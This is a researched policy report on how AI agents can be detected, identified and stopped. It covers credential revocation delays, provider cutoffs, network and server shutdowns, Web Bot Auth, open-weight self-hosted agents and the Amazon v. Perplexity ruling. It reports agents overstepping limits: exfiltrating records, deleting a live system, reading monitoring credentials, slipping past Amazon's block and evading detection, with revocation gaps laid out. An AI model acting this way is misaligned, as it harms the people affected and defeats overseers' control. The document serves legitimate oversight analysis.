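Even inside an organisation, a credential constrains an agent only where a system requires it. If the company's bank still accepts an old API key stored in the invoice agent's configuration file, the agent can keep paying invoices after its certificate has expired.

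## What can be done to an agent once it is found

Suppose a security team finds an agent on an employee's laptop copying customer records to an outside service, one every two seconds. The agent signs in to company systems as the employee and calls a commercial model. The team can revoke the credentials it uses, block it on the laptop, block its traffic or tell the employee to stop it. The model provider can stop serving it. If the agent ran on a rented server instead, the hosting company could shut the server down. Each party needs different information before it can act, and some measures take much longer than others.

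### Revoking its credentials

Whoever issued a credential can withdraw it, in this case the company's identity administrators. They first need to know which account the agent uses and whether it has other credentials, such as an API key in a file. If they disable the employee's account in Entra, the agent can't get new tokens, but the one it already has may still work. Microsoft's access tokens last one hour by default, and Microsoft acknowledges in its guidance on revoking access that this is a risk when access has to end sooner. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) puts the delay at up to 90 minutes.

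Entra can close this gap by notifying services when an administrator disables an account, resets a password or revokes a user's sessions. This is Microsoft's version of the CAEP notices described earlier. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns that a notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive.

Insinuator timed the process on four Microsoft services, with three runs for each type of event. SharePoint Online and Teams mostly refused the old token within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange Online, the mail service, often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to many other Microsoft services, took from a few seconds to several minutes. Three runs are too few for a reliable average, but these times are well below Microsoft's upper figure.

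Most services don't receive the notices. Of 740 Microsoft resources that Insinuator could check, only 33 supported them. Microsoft also lets some tokens last up to 28 hours because it expects a notice to end them early if something goes wrong. Insinuator found this longer lifetime on seven of the 33 resources. If no notice arrives, such a token can outlast an ordinary one by more than a day.

The team's choice of method also affects how quickly access ends. According to Microsoft, a change to an access policy or a user's group membership can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange, so it recommends revoking the user's sessions in urgent cases. If an administrator disables an account by mistake and then re-enables it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the account again, and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

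Revocation affects only systems that accept credentials from that issuer. Chan and colleagues point out that stopping an agent may also require stopping its sub-agents, and that nobody has a good method for telling when an agent has created one. A sub-agent with its own API key can keep running after the employee's account closes.

### Ending its access to the model

A model provider can refuse an agent's next request, which halts the agent's planning almost at once. To do this, the provider first has to know which customer account the requests come from. The security team knows the laptop and the employee, but it may not know the account if the employee pays for a personal subscription.

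Anthropic used this power against a whole agent product in early April, though its reason was cost. It stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate Claude plans with outside agent tools, beginning with OpenClaw, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Agents that run all day use far more computing than a person typing questions. Subscribers could continue if they bought extra usage or paid through an API key, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*. For some, this meant paying up to 50 times as much as before.

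In May, Anthropic let subscribers use outside agent tools again, but with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). The episode suggests that a provider can recognise one product's requests and refuse them for all subscribers. Refusing requests did not stop OpenClaw, which also works with other companies' models.

Google seems to have been stricter with some customers. In *Gemini API Access Disabled (403 ToS) After Using OpenClaw Agent*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users report losing access without warning after connecting OpenClaw or a similar tool to their accounts. One said they could still use Gemini in a browser, but that this was not what they paid $250 a month for. These are complaints from the affected users, several of whom were waiting for an appeal.

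A provider can also pause an agent instead of cutting it off. Chan and colleagues suggest holding suspicious activity until the user confirms it, as banks do when they suspect fraud. This could work even for business customers whose contracts forbid the provider from keeping logs, because the provider can check requests as they arrive without storing them.

As in the email example, a script the agent has already written can keep running without the model, so somebody may still have to stop the copying on the laptop.

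### Blocking it on the device or the network

The employer's IT department can block a program on a laptop it manages if it knows which laptop and which program. Microsoft's ready-made policy against OpenClaw can take up to eight hours to reach a device, so a team that knows where the laptop is may do better to disconnect it in person. A device block doesn't affect copies of the agent on unmanaged machines, such as the employee's home computer.

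The company can block network connections to the service that receives the records if it knows the service's address. It could also block the model provider's address, which would stop the agent from planning but would cut off every colleague who uses the same model for approved work. Either block works only while the laptop is using the company's network, and the Dutch employee quoted earlier avoided that network by using their phone.

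A company can also configure Entra to accept sign-ins only from approved network addresses. In all of Insinuator's measurements, the four services immediately refused a token from any other address. This is the fastest measure for which Insinuator reports timings, and it works well against a thief who uses a stolen token elsewhere. It doesn't help with an agent on an office laptop, because the agent's requests come from an approved address.

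### Shutting down its server

If the agent runs on a rented server, the hosting company can stop it without the operator's consent. According to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of self-hosted model servers, cloud providers can disable a machine, revoke its credentials or restrict its network access. These options often don't exist for home networks and small hosting services.

A hosting company can see how much computing a customer uses but not necessarily what it is for, so it usually needs an outsider to tell it which server is causing harm. Switching off a server is quick, but finding the right company, sending a complaint and waiting for someone to act on it takes time. The hosting company also has reason to check the complaint first, because the same server may also run a shop's website. A shutdown affects only that server, so an operator who has kept a copy of the agent can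 start it again somewhere else.

### Ordering the operator to stop

An employer can order its staff to stop an agent, and a government can order a company to do the same. Whoever gives the order needs to know who the operator is but doesn't need access to the operator's systems, so an order can cover an agent on a private computer even where no technical measure does. It works only if the operator is willing to obey or fears the penalty enough to do so.

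Orders of this kind include China's March notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices and the US rule that gave federal agencies until 3 April to meet the requirements for high-impact AI or stop using it.

The EU's AI Act applies to most agents, but most of its substantive duties cover only "high-risk" systems, a category that excludes many agents (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The EU has also postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. National market surveillance authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make it harder to tell which regulator is responsible, and that this could delay intervention.

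A regulator may not know who runs a harmful agent. Chan and colleagues imagine a regulator that receives reports of an agent running financial scams. If the transactions carry an agent identifier, the regulator can look up the company that runs the agent and ask it to investigate or shut the agent down. Without an identifier, the regulator has to trace the operator through payments, internet addresses or victims' accounts before it can order anyone to act.

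### The cost of delay

The agent on the laptop takes 30 actions a minute. The table shows how many more actions it could take during the delays described above if the team relied on each measure alone.

| Delay | What causes it | Further actions |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | Typical upper time for SharePoint and Teams in Insinuator's tests | 20 |
| 5 minutes | A slow response from Exchange in the same tests | 150 |
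| 15 minutes | Microsoft's upper figure for a revocation notice | 450 |
| 1 hour | A new token with the default lifetime, at a service that receives no notices | 1,800 |
| 8 hours | Microsoft's upper figure for the OpenClaw device policy | 14,400 |
| 28 hours | The longest-lived token, if no notice ends it | 50,400 |

Most of these are worst cases. On average, a one-hour token has half an hour left when the team acts, enough for 900 actions. The team can also use several measures at once, and the copying then stops as soon as one of them blocks it.

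The delay before anyone notices the agent can matter more than the time revocation takes. If the agent had started at midnight, it would have taken 18,000 actions by ten in the morning. A revocation that took 15 minutes would add 450, about 2% of the total. Cutting the revocation time to one minute would prevent 420 actions, whereas noticing the agent an hour earlier would prevent 1,800.

The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm. An agent that copies one customer record at a time does about twice the damage in twice the time, but another agent might do all its damage in a single step. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Even a 40-second revocation would have come too late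 unless somebody had foreseen the deletion.

### Self-hosted agents on open-weight models

As in the third email setting, most of these measures are unavailable when a person runs both the agent and an open-weight model on a private computer. The model's developer can't recall downloaded copies, and if the agent has no company credentials, the company has nothing to revoke. The home internet provider can still cut the connection, websites can refuse the agent's requests, and an authority that identifies the operator can order them to stop.

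The model itself may also refuse fewer requests. Bollinger and colleagues cite Sokhansani's 2025 analysis of 8,608 repositories of open-weight models modified to remove safety training. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe prompts, compared with 19.2% for the originals. People had downloaded the modified models 43.1 million times, though one person may account for many downloads.

#### What scans of exposed servers found

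Nobody knows how many people run such agents, but researchers have counted some of the servers that could support them. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. It normally accepts requests only from that machine, but an owner can open it to the internet, deliberately or by mistake. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, used the internet scanner Censys to find 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries. Just over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

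Far fewer were online at once. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports about 21,100 on a single day. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its servers only once, while about 23,000 persistent servers accounted for roughly three-quarters of all observations.

About 48% of the servers reported support for tool calling, which lets a model use other software to run code or fetch data. SentinelLABS takes this as evidence that people are connecting models to other systems. But many models have this feature, and a server can report it even if nobody has connected a tool, so the figure is not a count of agents. The scan also misses every server that keeps Ollama's default setting or uses another program instead of Ollama.

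The location of these servers affects who could shut them down. In one classification, SentinelLABS found 32% on the largest cloud platforms, whose operators can disable a machine, and another 32% on telecom and home networks, where often only the owner can. It couldn't classify 16%. A different method put 56% on telecom companies' networks and left 19% unclassified, so the share that a large cloud provider could shut down is uncertain.

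Finding a server may not reveal who is responsible for an agent's actions. Anyone who finds an open server without a password can send it work while the owner pays for the electricity. If investigators trace scam emails to such a server, its owner may be a hobbyist who exposed it by accident when changing a setting.

#### How capable these agents can be

The best open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading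 closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Other measures give somewhat different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the gap on its own index averaged four months between January and May. In October it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight models*). Based on these figures, if all commercial providers refused to serve agents for a particular harmful task, a downloadable model of similar ability would probably be available within about three to seven months.

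That ability can already be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

The strongest open-weight models are too large for an ordinary home computer. Kimi K3, an earlier model in Moonshot's series, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the most common format on the exposed Ollama servers, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory. That is the combined memory of 44 RTX 5090s, which are among the best graphics cards for home gaming. Most people who want to run such a model would have to rent the hardware.

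Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single RTX 5090 can run smaller models that match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers may tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real gap could be longer. A software engineer whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed called models on hardware worth under $5,000 "really not that smart". Agents using such models may be unable to complete long and difficult projects, but they can still send a customer file to the wrong person.

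#### What traces they leave in public

Bollinger and colleagues studied whether outsiders could detect agents using open-source intelligence, which is information anyone can lawfully collect. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists, focusing mainly on AI systems that escape human control. The traces they describe depend on where the agent and its model run.

Outsiders can see almost nothing of an agent inside a company's cloud account unless the company accidentally publishes a log or a dashboard. When a software vendor builds the agent into its product, outsiders can assess the vendor's security and any list of components it publishes. An agent that runs on a local machine but uses a commercial model has to contact the model provider at each step. One interviewee called watching for this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". It requires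 access to network data, though, and as with a company's own network logs, the agent's traffic stands out from that of ordinary programs only when its volume or hours are unusual.

An agent whose model runs on the operator's own machine doesn't produce this traffic, and Bollinger and colleagues describe its outside traces as "close to zero". If the agent writes software, it may contribute to public code repositories, where others can find its mistakes. One interviewee said that people increasingly keep AI-modified code to themselves because they don't trust its quality, which would shrink this source of evidence.

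The other public trace is a complaint. A forum owner whose site fills with spam, or a customer who receives a strange invoice, may be the only outsider to notice a self-hosted agent. Several organisations run public databases of AI incidents where people can report such events. These reports come after the agent has acted, and they depend on someone realising that something is wrong and reporting it. No government or company has committed to investigate them.

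Bollinger and colleagues propose a shared database to which people who run local agents could send their logs. Researchers could use it to learn what normal activity looks like, but Bollinger and colleagues accept that malicious operators wouldn't contribute.

### Oversight by compute providers

Companies that rent out computing hardware could oversee some agents that nobody else can. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues propose that these companies look for large deployments and ask the customers running them to prove that they have adopted measures such as agent identifiers or activity logs. A company could refuse to rent hardware to customers who didn't comply, so it could enforce these measures even for agents that use open-weight models.

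Chan and colleagues argue that this could work for large deployments because a customer running thousands of agents uses enough computing for the provider to notice. Renting is also usually cheaper than buying at that scale, and is already the normal way for businesses to run their IT. The size of the best open-weight models strengthens the argument. A security specialist told Bollinger and colleagues that a model near the frontier needs at least 8 to 16 specialised processors, and some designs need 72 or more.

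The provider would still have to find out what the processors are being used for, since a customer with 72 of them might be training a weather model. Chan and colleagues leave open how the provider would do this.

Small deployments escape because they use too little computing to stand out or don't run on rented hardware. Someone using a gaming card at home has no compute provider. Even the exposed Ollama servers on large cloud platforms mostly ran small models, and such a server looks like any other small customer's. The cloud company could switch it off after a complaint but would have no reason to notice it beforehand.

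To catch small agents, a provider would have to inspect many more customers in more detail. Suppose it has a million customers, and 1,000 of them run agents it wants to ask about. A test that detects 99% of those customers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 990 customers correctly and 9,990 by mistake, so about ten out of eleven inquiries would go to customers who don't run such agents.

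Even accurate monitoring reduces privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that compute providers could infer sensitive information about their customers from how they use the hardware. Because a handful of companies dominate the market, monitoring their customers would put much of society under surveillance. Governments or the companies could abuse the logs, and attackers could steal them. Chan and colleagues suggest storing the logs with several independent custodians and publishing how often governments ask for data.

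## Relying services as the place of enforcement

An agent on a home computer has no compute provider to switch it off, but it still needs other people's services to book a flight, move money or send an email, and each service can refuse it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) therefore proposes that websites, banks and other services make access conditional on measures such as labelling each request with an agent identifier. A bank might accept payment instructions only from agents whose identifiers come from companies it trusts. The identifier could also confirm that the agent has permission to make payments.

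Under this proposal, each service decides whether to serve an agent, using an enforcement point it already holds, so no central party has to control the agents. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home must either identify the agent or do without the service, just as a large company must. But a bank that refuses a payment cannot control what the agent does elsewhere.

Chan and colleagues expect many operators to comply with a service's conditions because it is convenient. An API, an interface built for programs, is usually easier for an agent to use than a page designed for people, and the service sets the conditions for using it. This argument has weakened since the paper appeared in 2024, because agents can now shop through ordinary web pages. Amazon has spent more than a year trying to keep them out of its store.

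### A signed request under Web Bot Auth

Programs have long identified themselves to websites with a user-agent string, a line of text in each request that names the software. Any program can send any name. A site owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask programs with certain names to stay away, but the file cannot block them.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that an IETF working group is developing, adds a signature that other programs can't copy so easily. Suppose the company behind Maria's travel agent uses it when the agent asks the airline to move her flight:

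1. The company creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a file at a standard address on its own website.
2. The agent's software signs part of the request with the private key. The signed part includes the airline's domain name, the time of signing, an expiry time and a reference to the key. The software adds the signature to the request, along with the address of the company's website.
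3. The airline's server, or a company that filters traffic for the airline, fetches the public key. It checks that the signature matches, that the domain name is the airline's and that the signature has not expired.
4. The airline decides what to do. It can serve the agent, limit it to certain pages, slow it down or refuse it. The standard leaves this choice entirely to the airline.

The signature covers the domain name of the site the request is addressed to, so a hotel website that receives a signed request can't reuse it to impersonate the agent at the airline. The minimum signature does not cover what the agent asks for, so someone who captured a request to the airline could attach its signature to a different request to the airline until the signature expired. The company can prevent this by including a one-time number in the signature, provided the airline keeps a record of the numbers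 it has seen.

A valid signature identifies the company that runs the agent. To learn whether Maria sent the agent and what she approved, the airline needs one of the credentials described earlier. The signature also isn't evidence of good behaviour, since a fraudster can buy a domain name and publish a key in a few minutes, so the airline needs a list of companies whose agents it will serve.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, proposed the method in 2025. OpenAI uses it to sign its ChatGPT agent's requests. AWS checks signatures in its web firewall and lets agents that use its hosted browser sign their requests. Visa based its scheme for purchases by agents on the same method.

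There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of agent traffic that is signed. A website can count the signed requests it receives, but to calculate a share it would also have to count requests from agents that don't identify themselves.

### Agents that browse like people

An agent can avoid the API and use the website as a person would, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, and this is the proposal's main weakness. The agent's requests then come from an ordinary browser, often on the customer's own computer and in the customer's session. Neither these requests nor those from people carry a signature, so a shop that refused all unsigned requests would also turn away its human customers.

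The shop therefore has to guess which visitors are agents from signs such as how the pointer moves or how quickly they fill in a form. Suppose it receives 1,000,000 sessions, of which 20,000 (2%) are undeclared agents and the rest are people. A detector that catches 90% of the agents finds 18,000 and misses 2,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the people, it flags 9,800 of them, so about 35% of the flagged sessions are human.

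The table varies how common agents are and how often the detector mistakes a person for one. The detector always catches 90% of agents.

| Agents among all sessions | People wrongly flagged | Agents caught | People flagged | Humans among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 5% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 85% |
| 20% | 1% | 180,000 | 8,000 | 4% |

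Even at 35%, the shop might reasonably ask flagged visitors for an extra check, but it would lose thousands of genuine customers if it refused them outright.

Chan and colleagues suggest tests similar to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software, but warn that these must keep working as agents improve. For high-risk actions, a service could demand proof of a human identity, as banks do when someone opens an account, though an agent might present a forged or stolen document. Chan and colleagues also leave open how people could prove that they are human without revealing who they are.

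Such a test also applies only at the moment someone takes it, so Maria can solve the puzzle herself and then let her agent carry on.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known dispute over an undeclared agent concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer, as Google Chrome does, and has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. According to Judge Smith's (2026) appeal ruling in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's website. When a customer has logged in, the assistant works inside that customer's account.

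Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. The dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string that identified the assistant. Such a string would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier to block Perplexity's assistant on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the assistant identified itself after the first block.

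#### The claims

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, a few days after sending it a letter demanding that it stop. In the letter, Amazon alleged that Perplexity was "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser", according to Payments Dive, and in the lawsuit it asked for damages and a court order against the company. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported that Perplexity had already rejected Amazon's complaints and accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition.

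Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA provision it used, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to help. The same appeals court dealt with a company that kept using Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the holding as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even when users have willingly shared their passwords.

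#### The rulings

In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. She also accepted that Amazon had lost well over $5,000, partly in employee time spent building tools to detect and block Comet. The order required Perplexity to stay out of password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data, according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

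On 4 August, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the injunction. Smith, who wrote the opinion, concluded that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all.

He begins with the meaning of "access", which the Supreme Court has defined in this context as entering a computer system or part of one. The customer's browser requests each page from Amazon, and the assistant then reads the page on the customer's computer. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The opinion quotes EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supported Perplexity, for this account of the technology.

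The court still had to decide whether Perplexity accessed Amazon's systems through the assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which Smith read to mean a person or company. He treated the assistant as a tool and held that the customer was the one using it to access Amazon's store. Sending instructions to the assistant did not by itself count as access by Perplexity. *Power Ventures* did not settle the point because the court there had assumed access without discussing it.

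Smith also noted that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve real ambiguity in favour of the accused. Under Amazon's reading, customers who used Comet might have been guilty of helping Perplexity break in.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which could damage customers' goodwill. Smith considered this harm abstract, particularly since the customers had chosen to use the assistant. Amazon's expert described security risks, but only one example involved a shopping website, and that site was not Amazon's.

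Kieran McCarthy, a guest writer on a law blog, had called the district court's decision "shockingly poor", and he wrote in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that the appeals court seemed to agree. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents" and should be able to set the terms on which agents enter (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The appeals court denied the request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

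The case then went back to the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint based on contract law on 21 September. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling rests on the court's understanding of how Comet works. The district court had yet to rule on the contract claims.

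#### What a service can still refuse

Under the August ruling, Amazon probably can't use these two hacking laws to make Perplexity stop offering the Comet assistant to Amazon's customers. The ruling does not oblige Amazon to serve Comet. The court judged only Amazon's chances of success, based on the evidence available at that stage.

Smith states in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. He leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and whether the answer would change if Perplexity exercised more control over the assistant. One possible example of more control is an agent that runs entirely on its maker's servers and logs in to Amazon from there. The court's point that only the customer's browser contacts Amazon would not apply to that agent.

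The customer's permission therefore matters for deciding who entered the account under hacking law, but it gives the agent no right to service. Amazon can block the agent by technical means if it recognises it, and it can hold customers to the terms they accepted. Enforcing those terms is awkward for a shop, because closing the account of a customer who broke them would stop the agent from using that account but would also lose Amazon the customer.

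On 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from its new assistant, Muse, Amazon used both its terms and a technical block against the assistant. Amazon began showing customers who sent Muse to the store a pop-up stating that an unauthorised agent's continued access broke the Conditions of Use. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, explains that Amazon relied on its terms because Muse had no user-agent name to put in robots.txt and Amazon could no longer use the hacking law.

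According to Amazon, Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, so Amazon must have recognised it in some other way. This suggests that a large company can detect at least some undeclared agents from a well-known maker. It doesn't show how many Muse sessions Amazon failed to detect, or how a small shop would detect an agent that one person had written at home.

### Whether services want to refuse

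The proposal depends on services wanting to refuse unidentified agents, but a shop that does so may lose the sale. Suppose a shop makes €5 on an honest order and loses €200 on a fraudulent one. If refused customers buy elsewhere, serving unidentified agents is profitable until about one in 40 of their orders is fraudulent. If half the honest customers would return and order themselves, refusing loses fewer sales, and the threshold falls to about one in 80. A shop with loyal customers can therefore afford to be stricter than a small competitor.

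This calculation includes only the shop's own losses. In the third email setting, the webmail service loses nothing by delivering the leaked customer file, so it has little reason to demand an identifier. Left to themselves, services will probably check agents most carefully where agents cost them money, which may not be where agents do the most harm to other people.

Services may also refuse agents for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Amazon told reporters that Meta's assistant, Muse, appears to capture and store customers' passwords, while Meta says Muse can use them without seeing them. According to Constantin, Amazon also objected that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its shopping pages. Amazon launched its own AI agent products in 2025. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as being about who keeps the relationship with the customer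 when an agent does the buying, and how money will change hands. An outsider can't easily tell how much of Amazon's decision came from concern about passwords and how much from concern about sales.

Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison supports a business's right to choose its partners. It fits less well when the agent acts for one customer who already has an account, like a friend placing an order at that customer's request.

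These motives affect whether agents identify themselves. Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself, which would have made it easy to block. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. OpenAI's agent signs its requests, which would make it easier to block than an agent that imitates a person. If services use identifiers mainly to refuse agents, honest makers have a reason to stop supplying them. A service that wants agents to sign has to offer something in return, such as faster access, fewer puzzles or machine-readable prices.

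### Privacy and the power of certifiers

Whoever decides which identifiers deserve trust could gain considerable power over what people can do online. Chan and colleagues warn that if useful services admit only agents from certified companies, people will feel strong pressure to use those companies' agents. The companies might log far more of their customers' activity than they need to, on their own initiative or because a government demands it. They might also serve some customers badly, such as those who need an agent that works in a language with few speakers. If only a few companies qualify, a fault at one of them could affect a large part of the economy.

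Web Bot Auth doesn't require a central certifier, since anyone with a website can publish a key. But many site owners let the company that filters their traffic decide which agents to allow. Cloudflare says it handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, so its list of acceptable agents could matter more than any single site's preferences.

Chan and colleagues' first reply is to make certification free. People could add identifiers to their own agents with open-source tools and use an automated certifier modelled on Let's Encrypt, without having to switch to a large company's agent. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a domain name. A similar certificate could help a bank recognise a returning agent, but it would not give the bank any reason to trust the agent on its first visit. A bank that wants more assurance would need a stricter certifier, which would bring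 back the worry about the certifier's power.

They also suggest starting with voluntary standards, so that services can learn where identifiers help before anyone makes them compulsory. They accept that not everyone would take part and that services might learn nothing about malicious use from a voluntary standard. A related suggestion is that services keep serving agents without identifiers, but courts consider the missing identifier when deciding whether an agent's user is legally liable for harm. Users would then keep their access to services but still have a reason to identify their agents. A court can do this only after someone has traced the agent to its user.

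The most practical reply is to limit the checks to services where misuse would be especially dangerous. Chan and colleagues cite scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, and would prioritize business uses over personal ones. Most people could then use agents for shopping or travel without a certificate. The services that did check would have fewer customers and a stronger reason to accept losing some of them.

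Limiting the checks also makes undeclared agents less of a problem. A laboratory supplier that verifies the identity and purpose of every buyer doesn't have to work out whether a person or an agent filled in the order form. An online shop with a million sessions could not verify every buyer this way without driving away many customers.

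## What visibility achieves without control

A bank or a shop can refuse an agent it recognises, but many people who find out about an agent have no way to refuse it. Someone who keeps receiving fraudulent invoices, for example, may know which agent sends them and still be unable to stop the next one. Knowing about the agent can help in other ways, but each depends on its own conditions.

### The argument for visibility

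*Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, begins with the danger that, when people are removed from a process, an agent can take many consequential steps before anybody notices. Some effects may take years to appear. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company tells an agent to keep finding the employees who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens applications, conducts interviews, decides whom to hire and then assesses the people it hired. If the agent is biased, each decision may look reasonable on its own. The bias may become apparent only when somebody compares many companies that hire this way, which requires records of where such agents are in use.

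Chan and colleagues compare visibility into AI agents with the ways people monitor each other. Employers review their staff's work, shareholders commission audits and citizens make freedom of information requests. The people who get this information can usually act on it. Employers can dismiss staff, for example, and citizens can vote. People harmed by a stranger's agent often have no similar way to act on what they learn.

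The paper proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Whoever designs an identifier has to decide which of the agent's outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an agent was involved. On a bank transfer, for example, the bank might see the identifier while the recipient does not. The identifier can also link to a fuller record of the agent's goals, tools, user and developers.

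Monitoring software checks an agent's actions as they happen. It suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on sending out sensitive data, because it has to decide at once. It can also combine information about several agents to detect patterns that look normal in any one of them, such as price increases that happen together and may indicate collusion.

Logs let investigators work out what happened and which of the user's choices led to it. Chan and colleagues would keep some logs long after an agent has stopped, because its effects may appear late or its user may start a successor with the same memory. They do not call for adopting these measures immediately, because the drawbacks need more study. They also state that visibility "is not by itself sufficient".

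### What each benefit depends on

Warnings can protect people whom an agent has not yet reached, if those people receive the warning in time, can recognise the agent and have some way to avoid it. A warning about an account name is of little use once the operator has opened a new account.

Finding the person responsible requires connecting the agent to its operator. An identifier can make that connection if its issuer checked who the operator was. Without such an identifier, a regulator could use payment or internet records to find the operator, but an ordinary victim cannot demand those records.

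Visibility can also deter operators, but only if they expect to be found and care about the consequences. Suppose someone would earn €500 from an agent that sends spam and would lose €10,000 if caught. A person who weighs only the money will not run it if the chance of being caught is above 5%. If investigators trace one operator in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed €50,000 to deter that person.

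A court deciding who pays for the harm needs surviving records that it has reason to trust, a defendant within its jurisdiction, and a legal duty that the defendant broke. The company that ran the agent often holds the best records, and it may also be the defendant.

Compiling statistics for policy is less demanding, because a government can learn how people use agents without identifying individual agents. But it has to know roughly what share of agents it is counting and keep using the same definition of an agent. Otherwise a count can rise because reporting improved, as happened with the US federal AI inventories.

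### What visibility costs

If an agent arranged a person's medical appointments, paid their bills and answered their letters, its log would record much of that person's life. Chan and colleagues point out that agents may be easier to watch than people because one company sees everything an agent does. They propose limiting how many records each party can see, and in how much detail. Policymakers might get only totals, while an investigator who wanted a named user's records would have to show a compelling need. They cite the US futures regulator, which collects traders' identities only above a certain trading volume.

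Information about agents is also useful to attackers. A list of a company's agents, with their owners and permissions, shows which ones are most worth hijacking. Monitoring systems can become targets too. During the July break-in described below, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored on the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

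A less obvious harm is false assurance. A team that can see part of a problem may fix that part and wrongly conclude that the danger has passed, as OpenAI did a few days before the break-in.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. After a surge of poor AI-written code, they began requiring every submission to involve a human who understands the code. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the proposal.

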